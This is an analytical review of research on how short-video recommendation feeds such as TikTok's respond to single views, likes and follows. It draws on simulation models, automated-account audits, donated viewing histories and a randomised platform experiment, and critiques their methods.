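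A diversity rule takes effect immediately. If a feed allows at most two illness clips in any ten videos, the topic can't dominate the feed, however often she watches it. But the rule doesn't prevent smaller increases, such as a rise from 10% to 18%. Stronger rules can also make the feed less satisfying. In simulations, *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) found that recommending purely for engagement split users into more clusters of opinion, and that a strong enough correction reduced the clustering but also lowered satisfaction.

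### Published models of feedback loops

In the urn model, viewing an item changes only the feed. Several published models assume that it also changes the user, and this assumption produces their most alarming results.

Jiang and colleagues at DeepMind represent a user's interest in an item as a number that can rise or fall without limit. The higher the number, the more likely the user is to click. Clicking on the item raises the number, and ignoring a recommendation for it lowers the number. They prove that, under mild conditions, a user's interest in an item she sees again and again drifts to an extreme, a process they call degeneration. This happens even if the system recommends items at random, and the recommender affects only how fast it happens.

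Their simulations used 100 items, shown five at a time for 5,000 steps. Every recommender except the random one soon narrowed the feed to about five items. Adding a little random noise to a recommender that knew the user's interests perfectly sped up the drift, because the noise helped it find the items that hooked her fastest. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. Steadily adding new items could stop the drift, at least for recommenders that explored. This may help less in a video feed, where thousands of new clips can still be about the same illness.

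The result depends on the assumption that clicking increases interest and nothing returns it to a resting level. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues show that interest settles down if it does move back towards that level, as it might if people got bored. A single click has little effect in their model. In the simulations, one response changed the interest number by at most 0.01, which would move a 50% chance of a click to 50.25%, and the extremes came from thousands of repetitions.

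Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, criticise that model because in it a reaction to one item reveals nothing about similar items. Their own model scores posts by comparing embeddings, much as X's search does, and turns each score into a predicted chance that the user will like the post. They assume that her true chance is a little higher than predicted when the score is positive, and a little lower when it is negative. Training on her responses raises the positive scores, but her true chance is again higher than predicted, so the next round of training raises them further. They prove that this process has no stable equilibrium. If the features of the posts are uncorrelated, every positive score keeps rising and every negative score keeps falling.

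The proof depends on the assumed gap between the user's true and predicted behaviour, because without it the expected change in her embedding is zero. The assumption is also strange, because it defines her taste relative to the system's latest prediction, which leaves her with no taste of her own to return to.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook with two groups of about 37,000 users each. Borderline nudity had made up more than 25% of the videos these users saw over a week. For one group, Facebook multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. Over three weeks, this group saw less of that content than the other group, by a growing margin, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The experiment is good evidence that a platform can interrupt a narrowing feed without losing engagement. It doesn't test whether the users' tastes had drifted or how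 the narrowing began.

Recent models give users more ability to resist the recommender's influence. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user can click less as her opinion moves away from its starting point, which limits the drift. The platform does best when she clicks at a fixed rate however far her opinion moves. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) also lets users choose from items they already know about, without the recommender. But *Stay or Stray* (2026) notes that models of changing preferences typically treat engagement as an external input, and that few researchers have studied how users and model parameters change together.

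Simulated feeds can also seem more influential than they are if they show users more posts. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), recommendations increased polarisation among simulated users, but they also increased the number of posts each user saw. When the researchers matched the number of posts, the difference in polarisation shrank but didn't disappear.

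It may be harder to leave a narrow feed than to enter one. In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) simulated recommendations for users in the MovieLens film data. Long exposure to the recommendations narrowed what users saw, and an individual could then hardly broaden it by changing only their own ratings. An urn model with forgetting predicts that leaving is easier, because it counts only what the user has viewed. When a system also relies on similar users, their behaviour can keep the user's recommendations from changing. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) proposes separate measures for how much a user's past behaviour shaped their present feed and how much new behaviour could change it.

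### Changes that have nothing to do with the topic

One interaction can also change a feed in no particular direction. In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (2022), Oh, Ustun and colleagues trained recommenders on four datasets, including music plays and Reddit posts. They deleted, inserted or replaced one randomly chosen interaction by one user, then retrained each model with all other sources of randomness held fixed. The recommendations changed drastically for all users, including those with no connection to the altered record. Accuracy barely changed, with a standard score for one model going from 0.8250 to 0.8241.

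Many different rankings can evidently predict behaviour about equally well, and a tiny change in the data can change which one training produces. The datasets had only 980 to 4,675 users, so the effect may be weaker on a platform with a billion users. Still, anyone comparing two accounts has to check whether the new videos are closer to the watched topic, not just whether they differ.

### Predictions for real feeds

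If feeds behave like these models, one view should noticeably change a new account's feed and hardly change an old one's, unless the topic is new to the old account's owner. In the Beta example, the change is 8 percentage points for the new account and less than 0.1 for the old one. Equally large effects on both would suggest that the system quickly discounts older views, in which case the effect should also fade within a few dozen videos once the user stops watching the topic.

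In models with forgetting, the effect of one interaction should last only if the user keeps watching clips on the same topic. A researcher could test this by showing two new accounts the same first clip, then having one watch every later clip on that topic and the other skip them all. If the topic stayed as common on the second account as on the first, either the models would be wrong about that feed or the platform would be relying on something other than what the account watched.

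A topic should persist more in the feeds of accounts that watch everything than in most people's feeds. A person who dislikes a topic skips it, and in the forgetting model skipping alone cuts the topic's expected share after 20 videos from 10% to about 1%. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, starts from a similar mismatch. Automated accounts that blindly followed recommendations reached increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content, but in records of real users, recommendations did not appear to be the main way people reached it.

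## Tests with automated accounts

Researchers can test how a live feed responds to user behaviour without access to its code. They create two accounts that match in country, device and settings, and give each a fixed rule. One might watch every clip about illness to the end while the other swipes past them. The two accounts treat all other videos identically. A program runs both accounts at the same time and records what each receives. If the first account gets more clips about illness, the difference in behaviour is the likely cause, since a news event or a software update would have affected both feeds.

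An automated account also has no tastes of its own, so researchers can use one to distinguish a feedback loop from a fixed taste, which may not be possible with viewing records alone.

Even two accounts that behave identically receive different videos. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) reports 11 control tests in which both accounts only scrolled. On average, 66% to 70% of the posts differed between the two. A similar difference between an active account and a passive one would therefore not be evidence of an effect. To show an effect, the two accounts have to differ by more than two passive accounts do, or the active account's extra videos have to match the topic it watched.

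The accounts are also poor imitations of people. They have no moods and no friends who send them videos, and they follow their rule without exception. Most start with no history, which should make their feeds unusually sensitive if the Beta calculation is a fair guide. Most also use TikTok's website, because the phone app is harder to automate. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) is one of the few studies to examine both automated accounts and the records of real users.

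Platforms also try to remove automated accounts. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) reports that TikTok banned five of the study's accounts towards the end of the tests, and that 15 more were found banned afterwards. In Italy, TikTok banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up testing there.

### The Wall Street Journal's test of watch time

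In the best-known early test, from 2021, The Wall Street Journal created more than 100 automated accounts and assigned each a set of interests without disclosing them to TikTok. The accounts showed their interests by pausing on or rewatching videos with related hashtags or images, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *TikTok's Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal*. According to the blog post *How TikTok's Algorithm Figures You Out*, the Journal concluded that TikTok needs only the time a user spends on each video to work out what they want to watch.

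One account, kentucky_96, had received 224 videos in about 36 minutes when its feed settled on a clear theme. After that, 93% of its videos were about sadness or depression, 9to5Mac reported. The account had averaged under ten seconds per video, so it must have skipped many of the 224. It had lingered on a smaller number of sad videos by then, but the change still followed a series of consistent signals rather than a single pause.

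TikTok replied that the behaviour of bots isn't representative of real users. This is a good objection to the 93% figure, since a person who watches sad videos usually watches other things too. It is weaker against the finding about watch time, because these accounts could steer their feeds by lingering on videos. According to 9to5Mac, feeds also narrowed very quickly for accounts that the Journal had given diverse interests.

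### Watching compared with liking and following

In the summer of 2021, Boeker and Urman tried to find out which actions most affect TikTok's recommendations. They completed 39 test scenarios, most of which paired an active account with a passive one. Each scenario consisted of about 20 sessions, two a day, and both accounts typically scrolled through about 90 posts per session. Depending on the scenario, the active account liked some posts, followed creators or watched some posts for longer. In other scenarios, the accounts differed only in language or location.

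Following had the strongest effect of the actions tested, even though the active account followed only one randomly chosen creator every other session. That was about ten follows in 20 sessions, or one for every 180 posts. In one pair of accounts that tested following, similarity among posts grew by 21% on the active account's feed and 18% on the passive account's. Likes and watch time had almost equal effects. The paper's abstract ranks likes higher, but its results section ranks watch time marginally higher.

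Likes and long views had more effect when the account chose posts by topic than when it chose them at random. This suggests that the system responds to a pattern across several actions, and that a single like may have little effect. Location mattered more than the language setting. An account in the United States received mostly English videos even if its language was set to German or Spanish.

Boeker and Urman noted that a user can withdraw a like or unfollow a creator but cannot "unwatch" a video. If watching counts about as much as liking, users cannot undo part of what shapes their feed.

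In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues repeated much of this work and found a different order of effects. Their accounts scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. In some tests, the active account chose videos at random and in each session watched 25 of them for longer, liked ten, or followed five or ten creators. In others, it reacted to every video with a hashtag from a list of popular interests, such as cooking, pets and gaming. They concluded that watching had the strongest effect and following the second strongest, and that likes had a clear effect only when they reflected consistent interests.

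The evidence for this order is weak. When the active account watched random videos for longer, the similarity between its feed and the passive account's fell by 2.06% between the first 125 videos and the last 125. When it chose videos by hashtag, the drop was 1.35%. Most scenarios had only one pair of accounts, and a few had two.

Mosnar and colleagues got the opposite result with a second measure, the average popularity of the recommended videos, which should fall as a feed adapts to somebody's interests and moves from general hits to niche videos. It fell by 67% for accounts that liked or followed at random, compared with 18% for their passive twins. For accounts that watched random videos for longer, it fell by only 2%, compared with 38% for their twins. By this measure, liking and following had much more effect than watching.

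After the experiment, the researchers asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts, as European law allows. The watch histories matched what the accounts had done almost exactly, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same thing happened to ordinary accounts that used only the website, while likes and follows made in the phone app appeared as expected. TikTok's recommender may therefore never have received many of the likes whose effect the researchers were trying to measure. Boeker and Urman also used the website, although the changes they saw after follows suggest that at least some follows counted in 2021.

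The results on watch time don't have this problem. In the 2025 tests, watching only part of a matching video had little effect on how many more such videos the account was shown. Watching it twice had only slightly more effect than watching it once, but watching it four times had a strong effect. Boeker and Urman had seen some feeds change faster when the account watched chosen posts for 25% of their length than for 75%. Mosnar and colleagues suspect a design flaw in some earlier tests, where accounts had watched the videos "of interest" for a smaller share of their length than the other videos. This would have signalled the opposite of what the researchers intended.

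### How soon a feed changes

Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the speed of the change more directly in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*. Between June and August 2024 they ran 42 automated accounts, most of which watched around 3,000 videos over about a week. They assigned a third of the accounts an interest in gaming, a third an interest in food and a third both. They used a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to classify whether each video matched the account's interests, based on its description and hashtags. If it did, the account liked the video, rewatched it one to three times and followed its creator. If it didn't, the account watched only 5% to 10% of it.

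The researchers then used a statistical method to find the point where matching videos became markedly more common. They also calculated how often a matching video directly followed another, and how often it followed one that didn't match.

| Interest | Videos before the increase, on average | Matching share of all videos | Chance of a match after a non-matching video | Chance of a match after a matching video |
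|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67.4% | 67.0% | 68.4% |
| Food | 140 | 52.3% | 49.7% | 56.0% |
| Both | 93 | 67.2% | 64.1% | 68.3% |

The accounts' behaviour had a large effect. Food made up 52.3% of the videos on the food accounts, but only 2.3% to 3.6% on the first five gaming accounts. The journal version, *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026), also reports strong amplification, typically within the first 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of browsing.

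Most of those early videos didn't match, so the number of positive signals before the increase was much smaller. If food was as rare at the start as it was on the gaming accounts, a food account would have seen about four food videos among its first 140. Gaming had crowded out other topics on those accounts, though, and food made up 6% to 8% of their non-gaming videos. At that rate, a food account would have seen eight to eleven before the increase. By this rough estimate, four to eleven videos were enough to trigger it. Each brought a like, a follow and at least one rewatch, so even four would have supplied at least a dozen signals.

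The first food video may have had an effect that the estimate doesn't reflect. When a topic makes up only a few percent of the feed, a small rise is almost impossible to see on one account, and the statistical method detects only clear, lasting changes. The design also can't separate the effects of the three actions. For example, following a creator may bring in more of that creator's videos even if the system infers nothing about food.

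Once the feed had adapted, the latest reaction seems to have mattered little for the next video. On the gaming accounts, a gaming video was only 1.4 percentage points more likely after a match than after a non-match, and on the food accounts the difference was 6.3 points. But some of the effect may have come later. Boeker and Urman found that TikTok's website loaded about 30 posts at a time, so the platform would often have chosen the next video before the account reacted to the current one.

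No feed showed only matching videos. Even on the gaming accounts, about a third of the videos were about something else. The more matching videos an account received, the fewer different hashtags appeared in its feed, with a correlation of −0.92 for gaming and −0.80 for food. This is partly because videos about the same subject tend to share hashtags. Matching videos were longer on average than the rest, so personalisation didn't favour the shortest clips, at least for these two subjects.

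During the experiment, TikTok removed the accounts that had no interest, so Baumann and colleagues could not use them for comparison. Instead, they used each account's own feed before the increase and the amount of gaming or food content on accounts with the other interest.

*AutoLike* (2025) proposes a program that learns by trial and error which actions push a feed towards a topic. Most audits instead use a script that the researchers fix in advance. Because the program has to try many actions in succession, it is better suited to finding which signals steer a feed than to measuring the effect of a single signal.

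### Accounts posing as teenagers

For Amnesty International's *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher set up three TikTok accounts in France, registered them as 13-year-olds, and operated them by hand in July and August 2025. The researcher watched videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipped everything else. All three accounts received sad videos within the first five minutes, before they had signalled any preference. After 15 to 20 minutes, almost all of the videos they received were about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. Within three hours of use, all three accounts had received videos expressing suicidal thoughts.

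These accounts had no passive twins, so Amnesty also ran 12 automated accounts. The researchers downloaded the viewing history of one hand-operated account and had new accounts replay its first 150, 200, 250, 300 or 393 videos on a real Android phone. Each video played for as long as the original account had watched it. Two accounts replayed each of the five histories, and the other two watched only harmless videos as a baseline. After a 30-minute wait, the researchers collected 201 recommendations for each account without sending TikTok any further reactions, so the recommendations could reflect only the supplied history.

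When sad videos that the account had watched made up 4.9% of the history, almost 13% of the recommendations were sad, and when they made up 7.6%, the share was 16%. TikTok's records contained between 132 and 355 of the replayed videos, depending on the history, so 4.9% is about six to seventeen sad videos.

The jump from 4.9% to 13% overstates the system's response because the first figure leaves out sad videos that the original account skipped, while the second includes every sad video that TikTok recommended. Comparing accounts is more informative. Those that had watched more sad videos generally received more of them, but each figure is based on only about 400 recommendations, so chance alone could produce the gap between 13% and 16%. Videos about self-harm and suicide made up a smaller share of the recommendations than of the history, though their share of the recommendations also rose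 as the accounts watched more of them.

TikTok did not comment on these findings before publication. In March 2025, it had replied to an earlier letter from Amnesty International with a list of well-being measures, most of which Amnesty says were already in place during its 2023 research. TikTok has also told European regulators that it tries to prevent concentrated content about subjects such as sadness and hopelessness. Amnesty found no sign of this on the accounts it operated by hand. The automated accounts received a more mixed feed, with at most 21.4% depressive or self-harm content, partly because some of the original videos were no longer available to replay.

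### YouTube Shorts without an account

Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms*, studied YouTube's recommendations without logging in. Using a browser with no history, their program opened a Short about the territorial dispute in the South China Sea, watched it for 3, 15 or 60 seconds, and scrolled through 50 recommendations, watching each for the same length of time. For ordinary YouTube videos, it collected the top five recommendations beside each video, then the top five beside each of those, and so on.

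On Shorts, the recommended videos almost immediately had far more views, likes and comments than the starting videos. The rise was more gradual for long videos. The text accompanying the Shorts also became more joyful and less angry, beginning with the first recommendation, which came after the program had watched only one video.

The test still doesn't measure the effect of watching the first Short. That would have required identical browsers that opened a Short on another subject or skipped the first one. Without that comparison, YouTube may recommend the same kind of popular, cheerful videos to anyone it knows nothing about. The program also couldn't show an interest later, because it watched every video in a run for the same time. In the 60-second runs, YouTube placed an advertisement in every fifth position. Dagtas and colleagues had not filtered these out, and they caused regular dips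 in popularity and anger that were unrelated to the recommendations.

### A test of exactly one action

All the TikTok accounts in these tests repeatedly sent the same kind of signal. The results are good evidence that a feed can turn towards a topic within an hour or two, and that watching alone can be enough. They don't isolate the effect of a single like, pause or view, and there appears to be no published test that does so on a live feed. Boeker and Urman came closest by having an account follow one creator in every second session, but they compared feeds over the whole series, during which the account followed about ten creators.

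Amnesty's replay technique could be the basis for such a test. Kaplan and colleagues also clone accounts in their study of TikTok's controls. A researcher would give many new accounts the same history of, say, 300 videos, none about illness. Two groups of these accounts would then open the same clip about multiple sclerosis. One of the two, chosen at random, would watch it to the end, and the other would leave after a second. A third group would never see the clip. Leaving early is also a signal, so without the third group the researcher couldn't tell whether watching had raised the number of illness videos or skipping had lowered it.

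After a short wait, the program would collect the next 200 recommendations from each account without reacting to them. People who didn't know which group an account belonged to would count the videos about illness. The researcher would also download each account's data to confirm that the platform had recorded the view.

The number of accounts required depends on the size of the effect. Suppose illness makes up a share p₀ of the videos without the view and p₁ with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

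accounts = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

where m is the number of recommendations from each account and ρ measures how much more alike videos on one account are than videos on different accounts. The table assumes that ρ is 0.01.

| Share of illness videos | Recommendations counted per account | Accounts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 3% to 6% | 200 | about 11 |
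| Rises from 3% to 4% | 200 | about 80 |
| Rises from 3% to 6% | 20 | about 45 |
| Rises from 3% to 4% | 20 | about 315 |

The 2025 repeat of Boeker and Urman's work usually used one pair of accounts, which would be far too few to detect any of these changes. More recent audits have been large enough. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments with automated accounts. *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) reports results from about 200 accounts, which watched more than 217,000 different videos.

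The same design could measure how the response grows with the number of clips watched if further groups watched two, five or ten clips about illness. Giving the accounts longer shared histories would test whether an established account is less sensitive than a new one. To test the models with forgetting, the researcher would have to let the accounts react again, with some watching any further illness clips and others skipping them.

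## Viewing histories donated by real users

People using a feed may finish one clip about illness, skip the next and put the phone down halfway through a third, without following any fixed rule. To see how feeds respond to such behaviour, researchers ask TikTok users for copies of their viewing histories.

### What the files contain and leave out

European law requires TikTok to provide these copies, and the company also offers them in the United States. A user requests the file in the app's settings, and TikTok usually takes a few days to prepare it. The user then has four days to download it, according to Fortune (2025).

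*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) draws on files from 347 people, containing 9.2 million video views from July 2020 to February 2022. People donated the files through a website that removed private messages, profile details and IP addresses before the upload. They chose which other parts to share and received between $5 and $20. The researchers advertised for Americans, but 52% of the donors who answered a survey were in Africa, and 91% were 34 or younger. Some people tried to sell the same history twice, and the researchers caught 31 duplicates.

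Many people drop out before donating anything. For *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users and invited all of them to donate their histories. Only 187 took part, and 107 of their histories were usable. By then, TikTok's files covered only the last 180 days.

A donated file can include likes, shares, searches, follows and comments as well as views. But each entry in the viewing history contains only a link and a date, according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *Tiktok Video Browsing History*, so researchers have to infer how long somebody watched from the gap between one entry and the next. If the woman who saw the clip about multiple sclerosis donated her history, her file would show that the next video started forty seconds after the clip did. Researchers would look up the clip's length and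 conclude that she had finished it, even if she had looked away from the screen for half a minute.

Long gaps usually mean that the user took a break, so Zannettou and colleagues ignored any gap of more than 105 seconds. They could not look up the 17% of videos that had since disappeared or become private. In the study by Masood and colleagues, about 30% of each donor's videos were missing for such reasons.

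The files also leave out some of what users do. They don't record presses on "Not interested", according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025). Two months of likes were missing from the files of all 347 of Zannettou's donors, probably because of a fault at TikTok. A viewing entry contains only a link and a date, so it doesn't show whether a video came from the For You page, another part of the app or a friend's message.

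### The Washington Post's count of skips

The Washington Post collected viewing histories from 1,100 TikTok users for a project it published in 2025. The histories covered six months of 2024, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Spending hours on TikTok?*. The Post used the histories of nearly 900 Americans to compare how quickly different topics leave a feed. The Philadelphia Inquirer also published the article, as *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?*.

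The journalists sorted 14.8 million videos into topics by searching for keywords in the speech and on-screen text. For each video on a topic, they compared the number of videos on that topic among the user's previous 50 with the number among the next 50. If a user had seen two cat videos in the previous 50 and saw four in the next 50, the change was +2. They averaged these changes separately for videos that users watched at least 90% of and videos that users skipped.

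On average, a topic became more common after a user watched a video about it and less common after they skipped one. Offsetting one full watch took 1.3 skips for cats and politics, and 2.2 for mental health. Skincare was also "stickier" than politics, according to InsideHook's *Why Do Some TikTok Topics Linger Longer Than Others?*. Amy Russell, one of the donors, told the Post that she could not get ADHD videos off her feed by scrolling past them. About one in 11 of the videos in her feed concerned mental health.

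If these effects simply add up, the feed shows more of a topic when the user watches more than 1/(1 + s) of its videos, where s is the number of skips that offset one watch. This threshold is 43% (1/2.3) for cats and politics and 31% (1/3.2) for mental health. A user who watched four of every ten videos on each topic and skipped the rest would see fewer cat videos (4 × 1.3 − 6 = −0.8) but more mental health videos (4 × 2.2 − 6 = +2.8).

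Mahsau Cullinane, a TikTok spokesperson, objected that the Post's method was incomplete and did not match how the company's feed works. The objection isn't specific, but the method does have a serious flaw. Suppose a user sees four cat videos within a few minutes and no more that day.

| Cat video | Cat videos after it | Cat videos before it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | +1 |
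| Third | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Fourth | 0 | 3 | −3 |

If she watches only the first video, the change is +3 for that video and averages −1 for the skipped ones, so three skips seem to offset one watch. If she watches only the second, the changes are +1 and −1/3, which give the same ratio. The ratio is three because she skipped three videos for every one she watched, and it would be three even if the feed had been fixed in advance.

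The changes in the table add up to zero, as they would in any history, because every pair of nearby cat videos counts once as "after" and once as "before". So if the Post weighted all videos on a topic equally and classed each as either watched or skipped, its ratios had to equal the number of skipped videos divided by the number watched. The 2.2 for mental health would then mean only that users skipped 2.2 such videos for every one they finished, and the 43% and 31% would be the shares of videos these users finished, not thresholds. The 43% is close to the figure Zannettou and colleagues found for TikTok as a whole, where donors watched 45% of videos to the end.

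People might finish fewer videos about mental health because the videos are longer, or because people want them only occasionally, as the computer scientist Laura Edelson suggested to the Post. Neither explanation would mean that TikTok treats the topic differently.

The direction of the changes is more informative than the ratio, because arithmetic alone wouldn't make a topic more common after a watch. A feed that responds to watching would produce this pattern, but so would a feed that ignores the user, if people tend to watch the first video or two in a run on the same subject and then get bored and skip the rest. The Post's analysis therefore doesn't establish that the feed responds to watching, and it is poor evidence that mental health videos are harder to remove from a feed than cat videos.

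### What followed 83,000 likes

Masood and colleagues looked for a similar effect after likes and found none. They collected histories from 100 people, mostly aged 18 to 34, and analysed 2.65 million videos. A computer model turned the sound and pictures of each video into an embedding of 100 numbers, so the researchers could measure how far apart any two videos were. In one example, two gaming videos were 28 units apart, while each was nearly 60 units from a concert video.

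Many TikTok users believe that liking a video immediately brings more videos like it. If so, the videos shown after a like should be more similar to the liked video than those shown before it. Masood and colleagues made this comparison for 83,187 likes and 40,157 shares.

| Videos compared on each side | Extra distance after a like | Extra distance after a share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.60 | 5.34 |
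| 50 | 0.78 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The later videos were slightly further away in every case. Masood and colleagues take this as evidence that likes and shares do not influence the videos that come immediately afterwards. They suggest that the extra distance arises because people may be more inclined to like a video after seeing several similar ones, or because TikTok may treat a like as a peak of interest and switch to exploring other subjects.

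Practically all of the extra distance comes from the nearest ten videos. For likes, the extra distance totals 46 units over the nearest ten videos (10 × 4.60) but only 39 over the nearest fifty (50 × 0.78). From the eleventh video to the fiftieth, the later videos were therefore closer to the liked one by a total of about 7 units. If a similar video is typically 30 units closer than a dissimilar one, as in the gaming example, those 7 units amount to one additional similar video for every four likes. The same calculation for shares gives no additional similar videos.

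TikTok may have chosen some of the next videos before the user liked a video, as it may have in the tests with automated accounts. When Masood and colleagues watched people use TikTok's website, it loaded videos in batches of 5 to 11.

They also found that the topics a user watched most changed from day to day. They divided the videos into 100 groups by embedding and ranked the groups by each user's watch time. On a typical day, users spent about half their time on five groups, but roughly four of those five were different the next day. Over six months, a user's top five groups took up only 22% of their time.

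This suggests that a narrow feed on one day often doesn't last, but the turnover probably overstates how much the feed changes. The average donor saw 332 videos a day from about 52 groups, or roughly six per group, so a single long video could lift a group into the top five. The groups also reflect how videos look and sound. One group shows people talking to the camera while cooking, and another shows people speaking into microphones. A feed could stay focused on illness while moving between these formats.

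### What would have happened without the like

In the Post's analysis, a topic becomes more common after a user watches a video about it, but in the analysis by Masood and colleagues, similar videos become less common after a like. These results seem to contradict each other, perhaps partly because the analyses measure different actions and define similarity differently. The larger problem is that neither shows the counterfactual, which is what the same user would have seen next without the watch or the like.

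Suppose one in ten of a user's videos is normally about baking. By chance, she gets three in a batch of ten, and the third prompts her to press the like button. The next ten include two baking videos, instead of the one she would have seen without the like. The like has doubled the number of baking videos, but a before-and-after comparison shows a fall from three to two.

People's tendency to like a video during a run of similar ones can therefore hide a real effect. It would also explain why the extra distance in the like data comes from the nearest ten videos. In the Post's data, by contrast, if people watch early in a run and skip later, videos on that topic will seem to become more common after a watch even if the feed ignores the watch.

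The pairing argument from the cat example also applies to distances. The extra distance averages about zero over all the videos in a history, because each pair of videos counts once in each direction. So if similar videos become rarer after a like, they must become slightly more common after videos without a like. This increase follows from the averaging, so it doesn't show that ignoring a video brings more of the same.

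Comparing videos further from the like is fairer because a short run of similar videos affects the result less. That comparison gives an estimate of one extra similar video for every four likes, which is good evidence that the average like has little effect on the next fifty videos. The estimate would be misleading only if users had already been seeing unusually many similar videos for some time before the like.

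However, the average effect of a like may differ greatly from the effect of a like on a new subject. Only 66 donors supplied a list of likes, averaging about 1,260 likes each. Most of these likes probably went to subjects that TikTok had already identified as the user's interests, and mathematical models predict that one more such signal should hardly change an established account's feed. If one like in fifty concerned a new subject and brought ten more videos about it, the average would be only 0.2 extra videos per like, even though the user would notice a sudden change in her feed after that one like.

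Researchers could select likes on subjects that a user had not seen for several months, then compare each one with a video on an equally new subject that a similar user finished without liking. This would reduce the distortion from runs of similar videos but not eliminate it, because people who like a video may differ from people who only finish it, and those differences may also affect what they watch next.

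### How much of a feed matches earlier behaviour

*TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, by Karan Vombatkere and colleagues, estimates how much of a feed has some link to what the user did earlier, rather than following individual likes. It uses the first thousand videos in the histories of 220 of Zannettou's donors. The researchers counted a video as a match if, for example, it shared a hashtag or creator with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked or watched to the end, or if it shared a hashtag with any earlier favourite.

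Slightly more than half of the videos matched. Some would match by chance, since many videos share popular hashtags. To estimate how many, the researchers swapped videos between users at random, and about 20% still matched. They concluded that TikTok used people's interests to choose 30% to 50% of the videos. In the feeds of five automated accounts, most of which watched, liked or followed at random, 31% of the videos matched.

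The estimate is useful as a rough measure of personalisation in 2020 to 2022, but a match doesn't prove that the earlier action caused the later video. TikTok might show two football videos to someone in Nigeria because football is popular there. Swapping videos between countries breaks up such pairs, so the 20% may underestimate how many matches have nothing to do with the user's behaviour. A match can also involve any of dozens of earlier actions, so it's impossible to tell what a single action contributed.

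Users with the most matches had liked 14% of the videos they viewed, compared with 3% for those with the fewest. Followed accounts supplied 30% of the first group's videos and 2% of the second's. The researchers concluded that likes and follows do most to personalise a feed, whereas Mosnar and colleagues found in tests with automated accounts that watching had the strongest effect. But the matching rules would give people who like more videos more matches even if TikTok ignored likes. Someone who likes 14% of videos has about seven liked videos among the last 50 for a new one to match, while someone who likes 3% has one or two.

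These histories may not show what TikTok shows new users either. On the first day in the data, the average donor already followed about 40 accounts, which suggests that many had used the app before. After 120 days, the average was 350. Zannettou and colleagues found that videos from followed accounts still made up only about 10% of what people watched, so on an established account, one more follow may mostly take views away from other accounts the user follows.

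Zannettou and colleagues also expected people to finish a larger share of videos as TikTok learned about their interests. That share hardly changed over 120 days, although people went from liking 6% of videos from accounts they didn't follow to liking 12%. TikTok may have been learning slowly, or optimizing for something other than completed views, such as more time on the app. Average use roughly doubled within 80 days.

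### One extra video, assigned at random

A platform can supply the missing counterfactual by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports such an experiment on a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. The study used the company's own records rather than donated histories.

For about a week in the spring of 2022, the app promoted short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. It added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m., but only for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The bonus stopped as soon as one of the videos appeared in a person's feed, so nobody received more than one promoted video. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group and 2% of the second saw one of the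 videos.

The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. Use of the app at night rose by almost 15% in the promoted group and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Over those eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in the promoted group's feeds was also 3.9% higher than in the other group's, while the share of car videos was 1.8% lower.

These differences look small partly because most people in the promoted group never saw a reminder. If the bonus affected only those who saw one, the change for them would be about six times as large. Gaming would have risen from 3.9% of their videos to about 4.9%, or one extra video in every hundred. People on this app receive about 400 videos a day, so a single additional video seems to have noticeably changed what they were shown later.

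It is less clear how it did so. Luo and colleagues argue that the reminders revealed an interest in celebrities that the system had missed, and that it then recommended more of the categories that celebrity fans tend to see. But videos about celebrities rose only from 2.03% to about 2.10% of the feed, by the same calculation. People who stayed up later may also have seen more of what the app normally shows at night, since its ranking takes the time of day into account. Either way, the change over eight weeks includes the effects of everything these users watched after the reminder.

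Luo and colleagues also checked whether the effect depended on how much celebrity content a person had seen before. The increase seemed largest for people who had seen a moderate amount, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't show whether one video has a larger effect when its subject is new to the user. It also can't separate the effect of watching from that of skipping, because the company randomised only who was likely to receive a reminder, and users decided how to respond.

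## Experiments on "Not interested" and similar buttons

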